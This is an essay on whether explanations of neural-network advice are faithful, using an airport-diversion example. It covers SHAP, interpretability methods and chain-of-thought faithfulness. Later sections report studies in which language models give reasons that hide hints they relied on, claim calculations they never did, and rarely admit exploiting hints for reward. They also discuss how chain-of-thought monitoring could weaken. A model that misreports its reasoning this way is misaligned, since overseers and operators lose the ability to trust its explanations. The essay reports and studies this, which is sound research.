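A score of zero can be particularly misleading. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two inputs, A and B, which can each be 0 or 1. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is 1.5 when B is 1 and -0.5 when B is 0. For the case where both are 1, A alone guarantees the output. If every combination of inputs is equally likely, then v is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with only A known, 1.25 with only B known, and 1 with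 both known. The Shapley values are:

φ(A) = 1/2 × (1 - 0.75) + 1/2 × (1 - 1.25) = 0

φ(B) = 1/2 × (1.25 - 0.75) + 1/2 × (1 - 1) = 0.25

SHAP gives a score of 0 to the input that guarantees the result and all the credit to the one that makes no difference to it. These scores could be defended as a correct answer to a different question, because learning B does change the expected output when A is unknown. But operators already know both values and would naturally read a score of 0 as "this didn't matter".

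Létoffé and colleagues would keep the Shapley formula but set v to 1 if the known factors guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. A then gets 1 and B gets 0. For Cheyenne, neither score guarantees a rating of 0.6 without the other, so time and medical care get 0.5 each. These values at least show the operator that both matter.

nuSHAP's developers compared it with SHAP on 11 datasets, scoring how similar the two tools' rankings were from 0 to 1. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two. That seems too strong, since the average similarity was 0.84 on a simple dataset about iris flowers. But it was below 0.25 on six of the datasets and about 0 for handwritten digits. For complex models, nuSHAP checks its guarantees only against a sample of inputs, so a rare combination outside the sample could break them.

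When two factors carry nearly the same information, such as the distance to an airport and the time to reach it, equally accurate networks can rely on different ones, so a faithful ranking may change after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of all the factors can be both faithful and stable. Combining results from many models is one way to address this, but the ranking then describes the group rather than the network that made the recommendation.

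### What a more precise question can achieve

Defenders of attribution can reply that these results mostly show the problem with asking vague questions. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Bilodeau and colleagues, who prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in a factor. For larger changes, they recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model many times to find out.

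In one example, someone wants to know whether changing any of 10 features by 5% could change the output by more than 1%. Assuming the output never changes by more than the input does, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a network with 230,000 weights, that takes about 4.6 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. However, the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of features that change together.

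The standard methods are also exact for some models. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP recovers the parts of a model that is just the sum of a separate function for each factor. In the earlier weighted sum for Cheyenne and Denver, Shapley values with Denver as the baseline would equal each factor's contribution to Cheyenne's lead. But an operator could already calculate these contributions from the weights and scores.

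Günther and colleagues argue that this is no coincidence. They start with all the functions that the model might be, given its output for one case, and keep only those that would produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, which they measure by how well its functions can fit random noise. If we know only that a model has a slope everywhere, neither its gradient nor a counterfactual at one point is informative, because the model could still do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP explanations are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

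The explanations become informative if the model is known to be simple or well-behaved. Gradients require small slopes and curvature, counterfactuals require a limit on how fast the output can change, and SHAP requires a shallow tree. Alternatively, the developer can guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

A guarantee of this kind would solve the problem with the gradient at Cheyenne. The system could report that time determines the rating as long as the medical score stays above 0.6, and an operator who heard that the trauma center had closed would know that the explanation no longer applied. The guarantee is easy to work out for a network with two hidden units, but for a large network, the region that a program can verify may be too small to be useful.

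The negative results do not show that post-hoc explanations are usually wrong in practice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accepts that these methods can succeed in principle, but notes that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defense of SHAP based on its contributions to scientific discoveries and the more than 34,000 citations of its founding paper, but popularity doesn't guarantee success either. An operator who has to divert a flight often can't follow up a misleading score with another experiment, as a scientist can.

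### Do these explanations pass the five tests?

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what the operator takes it to mean. With Denver as the baseline, medical care gets +0.1, but Cheyenne's rating would stay at 0.6 if its medical score dropped to Denver's 0.6. An operator who sees the +0.1 might wrongly expect the rating to fall. The +0.1 comes entirely from the imaginary airport with Denver's arrival time and Cheyenne's hospital. Counterfactuals are safer because they state a change and its result.

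Every method here gives its results in terms of the network's inputs, so the results use the operator's terms only if the inputs do, as with runway length and arrival time. With radar images, the result is a heat map of pixels, and someone still has to guess why the highlighted area affected the output.

These methods do best on contrastive questions. A counterfactual can show what would put Denver ahead, and Shapley values can use Denver as the baseline. But the system has to let the operator choose the comparison. If the baseline defaults to zero or the average of the training data, the explanation makes a comparison with something other than Denver.

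**Correction** is the most serious weakness. The operator can correct a fact by entering a new medical score and running the network again, but can't change the network's priorities by editing the explanation. The bars in an attribution chart are results, so raising the one for medical care would not change the network. Neither would editing a rule in one of TREPAN's trees, which only imitate the network. To change its priorities, developers would have to retrain it or add something that adjusts its ratings. Operators therefore can't do much of the negotiation that NASA's pattern calls for, even if the explanation is perfectly faithful.

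Explanation methods vary widely in speed. Computing a gradient takes about as long as running the network a few times, and TREPAN can build its tree in advance. In tests by Létoffé and colleagues, SHAP took up to 28 seconds on average for tabular data and nearly five minutes for handwritten digits. A dispatcher could wait 28 seconds, but a pilot with a damaged aircraft would be better off with a single counterfactual.

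## Can a rationale be read from a network's internal workings?

A developer with access to a network can read every intermediate number in its calculation, and can change one partway through to see what happens. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers use this access to try to work out what the parts of a network compute. This could matter most for networks that process radar images, where methods that score the inputs can only highlight pixels.

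*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to interpret a network's internal workings. Researchers can start with a concept, such as a storm on the approach path, and look for something in the network that corresponds to it. Or they can split the network into parts without deciding in advance what to look for, guess what each part does, and test the guess.

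### Probes

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a concept from a network's activations, which are the numbers its units output for a given input. To build a probe for storms, researchers would label radar images by whether they show a storm on the approach path, run the network on each image, and record the activations at one layer. They would then fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those activations that is high for images with storms and low for the rest. If the probe also works on new images, the layer contains information about storms.

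But the network may not use that information. Suppose the min(T, M) network, which rates an airport by the lower of its time and medical care scores, had a third hidden unit, relu(S), for the airport's safety score. If the weight from that unit to the output were 0, a probe could read the safety score perfectly, but the score would never affect a rating. A probe can even succeed through correlation alone. If airports with long runways tend to have good hospitals nearby, a probe for runway length might work fairly well on a network that encodes only information about hospitals.

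Sharkey and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat a probe's result as a hypothesis and test it with a causal intervention, which means changing activations during a forward pass and checking whether the output changes. Setting relu(S) to 0 would leave every rating the same. Setting relu(T - M) to 0 would raise Denver's rating from 0.6 to 0.8, so the network uses that unit for Denver.

Interventions can also mislead. When researchers disable one part of a large network, other parts may compensate, so an important part can look unimportant. An intervention may also create a combination of activations that no real input would produce, and the network's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally behaves.

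Probes can also detect only concepts that someone thought to label. If a network's airport ratings depend on the time of day, probes for storms, fuel and hospitals will not reveal that.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network used to look for features without labeled examples. It learns to represent the original network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The list can be longer than the number of units in the original network, because networks can store more features than they have units (superposition).

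If x is the list of activations at one layer, a standard version computes:

f = relu(W x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here f holds the strength of each feature, and each column of D is the direction in which that feature pushes the activations. The result, x̂, is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimize:

‖x - x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all the feature strengths)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that favors using few features. Designers fix the length of each direction because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

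Suppose a network stores three facts about an airport in two units:

| Fact | Activations if only this fact is true |
|---|---|
| The only long runway is closed | (1, 0) |
| The nearest hospital has a burn unit | (-0.5, 0.87) |
| No de-icing crew is on duty | (-0.5, -0.87) |

Neither unit corresponds to one fact. But if each fact is rarely true, an autoencoder can learn the three directions and describe (-0.5, 0.87) with a single feature, the burn unit, at a strength of about 1.

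The penalty makes the autoencoder report the feature as slightly weaker than it is. With λ = 0.1, a strength of s gives a total of (1 - s)² + 0.1 × s, which is lowest at s = 0.95 rather than s = 1. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues attribute several biases to this kind of penalty and propose a design that reconstructs activations better for a given level of sparsity.

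Real autoencoders miss far more than this. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in which researchers replaced some of its activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In other work they cite, researchers predicted much of the reconstruction error from the original activations, which suggests that autoencoders systematically miss some of what the network represents.

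Checking the features themselves is harder, because nobody knows the true features of a real network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder than this artificial data, but the result shows that an autoencoder can produce a long list of mostly wrong features.

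### Who names the features?

An autoencoder would list the burn unit as something like feature 2. To name it, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this can produce a convincing label even for a randomly chosen direction. In one study they cite, people gave very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from.

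Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe some of their own mistakes in *Circuit Tracing*. For example, they labeled a feature in a language model as representing sums that end in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They caught the error because they could check the feature on every addition problem in the range they studied, but nobody could check a feature labeled "poor hospital access" on every possible flight.

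The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations had one. An autoencoder trained on routine flights might have no feature for a shattered windshield.

A feature can also be too narrow to match the concept an operator asks about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that a model completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became more specific as their number grew. A dispatcher who wants to know whether medical care mattered could face dozens of narrow features about hospitals, none of which means "medical care".

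### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features shows what the network represents, but a rationale must also show how those features led to the output. An attribution graph is meant to show this for a single input. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic build one by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features approximate what the units in the model's layers compute, so researchers can replace the units with these features and trace how one feature influences the next.

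For one input, the influence of a feature on a later one is:

influence = (strength of the first feature) × (weight of the connection between them)

The influences on a feature add up to its total input, much as the weighted scores add up to an airport's total in the Cheyenne example. Ameisen and colleagues hold some parts of the model fixed so that the influences add up this way. They also add "error nodes" for whatever the features don't reproduce.

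*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model released in 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have memorized the link between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

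The graph showed both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model to check the two-step path:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
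| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model completed the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate California features taken from a prompt about Oakland | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing because replacing Texas with California changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. A probe could have shown only that the model represents Texas somewhere. So "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is a faithful account of part of the calculation, but the direct connection also contributes to the answer.

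This is good evidence that a large network can contain steps a person would recognize as reasons, but it doesn't show that researchers can usually find them. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from the successes. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

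### What the graphs leave out

The features are a rough substitute for the original units. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer language model, replacing its units with the largest set of features left the most likely next word (or word fragment) unchanged in only 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues had left out cases where the model was wrong or very confident, so the match would probably have been better on all text. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret an error node. In a graph for a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

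The graphs also do not explain attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer B to features that mark the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A dispatcher who asked a language model to choose between Cheyenne and Denver might likewise learn from the graph that the model had marked one city as correct, but not why.

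Reading a graph takes time as well. Even after the software removes the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key steps within 10 minutes, but that understanding the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, plus time for the interventions. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that lets more people make such graphs for models whose weights are public, but someone still has to interpret them.

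### A disappointing test at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting prompts in which the user intends harm, even when the prompt disguises it. They trained detectors on some kinds of disguise and tested them on others. A good feature for harmful intent should have worked on the new disguises too, because it would reflect the concept and not the wording.

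Simple linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new disguises. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Those that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probes on the new disguises. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse, so the autoencoder seems to have discarded relevant information.

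The team gave this line of research a lower priority, although it did find the features useful for spotting accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results for this too with simpler methods.

Autoencoders are designed to find concepts nobody has thought to look for, so comparing them with detectors built to find a known concept is a hard test. Smith and colleagues still expect autoencoders to help researchers investigate unexplained failures. But an operator's display would have to identify particular concepts correctly, such as storms or medical care, which is much closer to the task on which autoencoders did poorly. Probes did better on that task, but they show only that the information is present in the network.

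### Words that a model is ready to say

A newer method produces words directly, without anyone having to label features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words a given set of activations tends to make a language model say, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts with a table for each layer:

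J(layer) = average of [∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)]

The part in brackets measures how a small change at one layer would alter the activations at the end of the network, for the current word and each later one. Gurnee and colleagues average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This is meant to separate what the model is generally ready to output from what it outputs in one context. To read a layer, they multiply its activations by the table and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score. The words with the highest scores are the readout.

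In one example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As the model counted, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In other cases, the readouts reflected a bug in code, or a suspicion that some search results contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the model.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these representations by suppressing them. The model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved in uninterrupted conversations too, and removing the representations that this training had added largely undid the improvement. Both results suggest that the words in a readout can reflect part of the calculation.

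These words are closer to the operator's terms than an unlabeled feature, but they lack the structure of a reason. Suppose the readout for a diversion included "hospital", "delay" and "far". The dispatcher wouldn't know which airport each word applied to, or whether it counted for or against that airport. The scores also measure how likely the activations are to lead to a word on average, not how much the activations affected this recommendation.

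The lens also has technical limits. The basic version covers only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss "trauma center". Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the lens does not find most of the model's features. The method also needs a vocabulary, so it would not work on a network that outputs only a rating for each airport.

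Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic researchers studying their own company's models. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on an open model. This shows that others can use the method, but it doesn't test the paper's larger claims.

### What would it take to answer "why not Denver?"

Suppose a delay at the hospital lowers Denver's medical care score from 0.6 to 0.5. The min(T, M) network then prefers Cheyenne:

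| | Cheyenne | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| relu(T) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| relu(T - M) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Rating | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A graph of the active units at Cheyenne would contain only relu(T), so it would attribute the whole rating to arrival time, even though Denver has the better arrival time. Denver lost because of a unit that is inactive at Cheyenne. Ameisen and colleagues leave inactive features out of their graphs by default, and compare pairs of prompts to find them.

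An explanation system for dispatchers could do the same with pairs of airports. It would run the network on both, list the features that differ, and copy values from one run to the other. Copying Cheyenne's 0 into Denver's relu(T - M) raises Denver's rating to 0.8, above Cheyenne's. The system could then report that Denver lost because it rates worse on medical care than on arrival time.

A computer could do this quickly for a modest network. If 200 features differed between the two airports, testing each of them in a network with 230,000 weights would take about 46 million multiplications. Testing every pair would take about 4.6 billion, which a computer could still do in seconds. The same tests would take far longer on a large language model.

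The human work is the slow part, and it would have to be done before the flight. Developers would need to train the feature finder on data like the airline's own, including rare emergencies. Dispatchers would need to help name the features, and someone would need to test those names on cases chosen to prove them wrong. After each retraining of the network, they would have to check the names again and probably redo many of them.

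The system would also have to detect when it has no explanation. Cheyenne's lead here is 0.1. If the named features accounted for 0.03 of it and error nodes for the other 0.07, a sentence about hospitals would mostly be a guess, and the system should report that. If it could explain only a quarter of cases, as Lindsey and colleagues could, dispatchers would usually get no explanation. Explanations that are accurate on average wouldn't be enough either, because a dispatcher always asks about a single case. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a simplified account of how a network does a task can match its average behavior well while being a poor guide to any single case.

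When the operator disagrees with the network, internal features have an advantage over a chart of attribution scores, because changing a feature changes the network's output. If a dispatcher thought the network gave too much weight to Denver's hospital delay, the system could halve relu(T - M) for Denver, which would raise its rating to 0.65. In a large network, though, the same feature may affect many other things. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of such changes reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. Developers would have to test any such control thoroughly before an operator used it on a real flight.

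A counterfactual is simpler when a network's inputs have familiar names. For example, with Cheyenne's medical care score, Denver's rating would also be 0.8. Sharkey and colleagues criticize the field for often failing to compare its methods with simpler ones like this. An internal method can be more useful when the network takes radar images as input, because a feature for a line of storms could be the first point in the calculation that a dispatcher would recognize. But the network may not have such a feature. One small network that Sharkey and colleagues mention learned to do a simple kind of addition with Fourier transforms, which break patterns into waves, instead of carrying digits as a person might.

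There is also little research to build on for this use. Sharkey and colleagues note that the vast majority of interpretability research up to early 2025 covered three families of models, one for images and two for text. Only a small share covered other networks, including those that plan routes or control vehicles. One of the closer cases they mention is a 2020 study in which researchers explained some failures of a network that learned to act by trial and error. They also say that interpretability research has so far produced few tools that make the most advanced AI systems safer in real use.

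## When a language model states its reasons, are they the real ones?

A language model is a neural network that can explain its advice in plain English, but the reasons it states may have little to do with how it reached its recommendation. If a dispatcher asks "why not Denver?", it can answer in seconds and reply to objections, without anyone tracing its units or naming its features. This would refute the 2017 warning only if the stated reasons were the real ones.

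### Rationales for a game-playing agent

In the same year as the NASA group's warning, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) showed in *Rationalization* that a neural network could produce reasons that people liked. They worked with an agent (a program that chooses actions) for the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. They recorded 12 people explaining their moves aloud as they played. From these explanations they wrote rules that produce a similar sentence for any move. They then trained a network to produce a suitable sentence for each move itself, given the move and the board before and after it.

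The network produced the kind of sentence that suited the situation, according to the rules, in 69% to 80% of test cases, depending on the map. Always using the most common kind would have succeeded in 17% to 20%. A typical game-playing agent picks the move with the highest expected score, but the translating network never received those scores, so its sentence about waiting for a gap in the traffic could fit the board and still have no connection with why the agent waited.

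Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationalizations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process", and that people who need more accuracy may need other explanations as well.

The researchers then showed 53 people videos of three robots that behaved identically. One gave the network's explanations, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. The participants found the robot that gave explanations the most satisfying. One participant said its explanations made it possible to get into the robot's mind.

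In a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained the network directly on more than 2,000 explanations from 60 players. In one study, 128 people rated its rationales above randomly chosen ones but below the best human ones. Human players made the moves in that study, so the ratings show that the rationales were plausible but can't show that they matched an agent's reasons.

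In another study, 65 people compared two versions of the network. One used only a 7 × 7 window around the frog, which is usually enough to play well. The other used the whole board and gave longer explanations that seemed to show planning ahead. The whole-board version gave 48 people more confidence in the agent, while 15 chose the other. The split was similar for explanations of mistakes and unexpected behavior. So most people preferred rationales that could mention parts of the board an agent with a small window would never have seen.

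One participant liked the longer explanations because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". That would not work if the network had not used the reasoning it stated. Ehsan and colleagues define rationales as explanations that "don't literally expose the inner workings of an intelligent system".

Users of these early systems also could not contest a rationale, and Riedl notes that the method can't answer an operator who asks for elaboration. Modern language models can respond to objections and elaborate when asked, and the same network both gives the advice and explains it.

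### How a model adds 36 and 59

Even when one network does both jobs, its explanation can be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) used attribution graphs to examine how Claude adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum roughly, and the other works out its last digit. For example, if the rough path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the other path gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95.

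When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

The explanation is still a good justification because anyone can follow it and confirm that the sum is 95. A language model's reasons for choosing Cheyenne could likewise be sound without having affected its recommendation.

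### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on the text so far. If the model recommends Cheyenne and then explains why, the explanation can't have influenced the recommendation. The model may construct this post-hoc explanation from what people usually write in such situations, much as the Frogger network did.

A chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, can influence the answer but doesn't always. Anthropic gives examples of both. When Claude had to use the square root of 0.64 in a problem, its chain of thought was faithful, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. Given a hint about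 the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by changing it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the chain much more on some tasks than on others.

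The same test would work for an airport recommendation. Suppose a model recommends Cheyenne after stating in its chain of thought that Denver's trauma center is 20 miles from the airport. Developers could change this to 2 miles and have the model continue from there. If it now recommends Denver, the sentence mattered. If it still recommends Cheyenne, the sentence may have been irrelevant, or Cheyenne's other advantages may have outweighed the shorter distance.

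### Do models mention the hints they use?

The most common test of faithfulness is to add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether it appears in the model's stated reasons. Young traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features such as an answer attributed to an authority. These features systematically affected the models' answers but didn't appear in their chains of thought.

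Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so operators can't take detail as a sign of faithfulness.

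Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. The faithfulness rate is:

rate = (influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

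Overall, the models acknowledged a hint in 69.7% of the cases where it changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

The result also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the main results, another language model judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach the answer. A second method counted any chain with certain key phrases as acknowledging the hint, and a panel of three models judged only the remaining cases.

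| Hint | Rate according to the main judge | Rate according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

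Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the main judge did not find that the chain relied on the professor's view. A model might, for example, note the professor's opinion and then present a separate argument that reaches the same answer.

A dispatcher can easily give this kind of hint by accident. Suppose the dispatcher writes, "I'm leaning toward Denver. What do you think?" The model might recommend Denver because of that remark but give the weather as its reason. The dispatcher would then mistake their own opinion for independent support. Similarly, if the model changes its recommendation after the dispatcher objects, the dispatcher can't tell from its new reasons whether the objection was sound or the model simply deferred to them. Bi-directional communication is supposed to catch errors on both sides, but in these cases it could reinforce the operator's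 errors.

Operators who see only a model's final answer may also miss an acknowledgment in its chain of thought. Using a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the prompts asked them only to select an answer, so some may have given one without any explanation.

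None of these percentages gives the chance that a particular explanation is faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in the earlier one. Young thinks the difference is probably due to more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The tests also use misleading hints, but much of what influences a good recommendation is useful. In one study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An operator needs to know about the helpful ones too. If a model relies on a colleague's note that a runway has reopened, for example, the operator may know the note is out of date.

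### When a chain of thought has to contain real reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a chain of thought may be informative even though it is incomplete. A model may tend to write out its reasoning without needing to, or it may be unable to do the task without writing it out. They consider the tendency less reliable, because future training could remove it.

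The argument about necessity comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Information passes through its layers in one direction, so an earlier layer can use a later layer's result only if the model outputs that result as text, which then becomes part of the input for producing the next word.

Suppose a model has four layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. A fuel plan takes ten steps, and each step needs the result of the previous one. The model can do four steps, write down the result, do four more, write down that result, and do the last two. It could not finish without the two written results. So for a hard enough task, some of the text must carry reasoning that the model uses.

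Choosing between Cheyenne and Denver on three factors takes far fewer steps, and a large model could probably do it without writing any of them down. The argument therefore gives a dispatcher little assurance that the stated reasons for a simple recommendation are the real ones, though it gives more for a long calculation of fuel and routes.

Even then, part of the reasoning may be missing. The model could write out the full fuel calculation but leave out the remark in the prompt that led it to prefer Cheyenne. Korbak and colleagues also note that a model could in principle use words in ways that people can't decode. Current models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human text.

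Training affects how far readers can trust a model's stated reasoning. When a user prompts an ordinary model to think step by step, the reasoning it writes is under the same pressure to look helpful as the rest of its output. Developers of reasoning models often reward only the final answer, which puts less direct pressure on the chain of thought to please readers but doesn't ensure that it gives the model's real reasons. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

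This creates a dilemma for designers of operator displays. Suppose an airline shows dispatchers the model's chain of thought, and the supplier trains the model to write chains that dispatchers rate highly. The text would probably become clearer and more convincing, but the ratings would reward plausibility, as in the Frogger studies. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing chains of thought to users, partly because showing them could lead developers to train the chains to look safe. The supplier could leave the chain of thought alone and have the model write a separate summary for the operator, but someone would have to check that the summary matched the chain.

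Korbak and colleagues mainly want to catch misbehavior, which is in one respect easier than explaining advice to an operator. A single sentence such as "Let's hack" can alert a monitor even if the rest of the reasoning is missing, but an operator who wants to dispute a recommendation needs to know the main considerations and how the model weighed them.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate chains of thought on legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it includes what a reader would need to reach the answer). These ratings could help designers spot confusing or incomplete explanations. But a clear, complete argument for Cheyenne could score well on both even if the model chose Cheyenne for another reason.

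The necessity argument could also weaken as designs change. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which can send information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word. In the fuel example, a model that went through its four layers three times could do all ten steps without writing anything down. The experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's.

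### Can a model report on its own calculation?

An explanation written after the answer could still be faithful if the model had some access to its earlier activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models have such access. In one test, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control prompt. The difference represents something like "all caps". Lindsey then added this difference to the model's activations in another conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

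When Lindsey injected a concept into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought and related it to loudness or shouting before it had written anything it could have inferred this from. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concepts in this way about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

In an experiment more relevant to explanations given after the fact, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also added the concept of bread to its earlier activations, the model treated the word as intentional. This suggests that the model's account of its reply depended partly on those activations, not just on the text.

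Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, the report must depend on that state, the model must not have inferred the state from its own output, and the model must register the state internally before putting it into words. The account of carrying the 1 fails the first condition. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer can still fail the second, because it may be repeating something from its training. Lindsey did not directly demonstrate that models meet the fourth.

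*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found similar abilities in models with public weights. With the main prompts, the models never reported an injected concept when there wasn't one. They became this reliable only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma3-27B reported injected concepts about as often when there were none as when there were.

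The same study suggests that this training also hides some of the ability. In one setting, Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections. When the researchers suppressed the part of its activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. But the model both detected the injection and correctly identified the concept in only 24.1% of cases, so it often detected an injection without correctly identifying the concept.

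If a model rarely detects what influenced its advice, an operator can learn little from its denial of an influence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an irrelevant remark influenced a recommendation, and the model detects such influences 20% of the time with no false alarms. If it reports an influence, the operator can believe it. If it reports none, the chance that there was one only falls from 50% to 44% (0.4 / 0.9).

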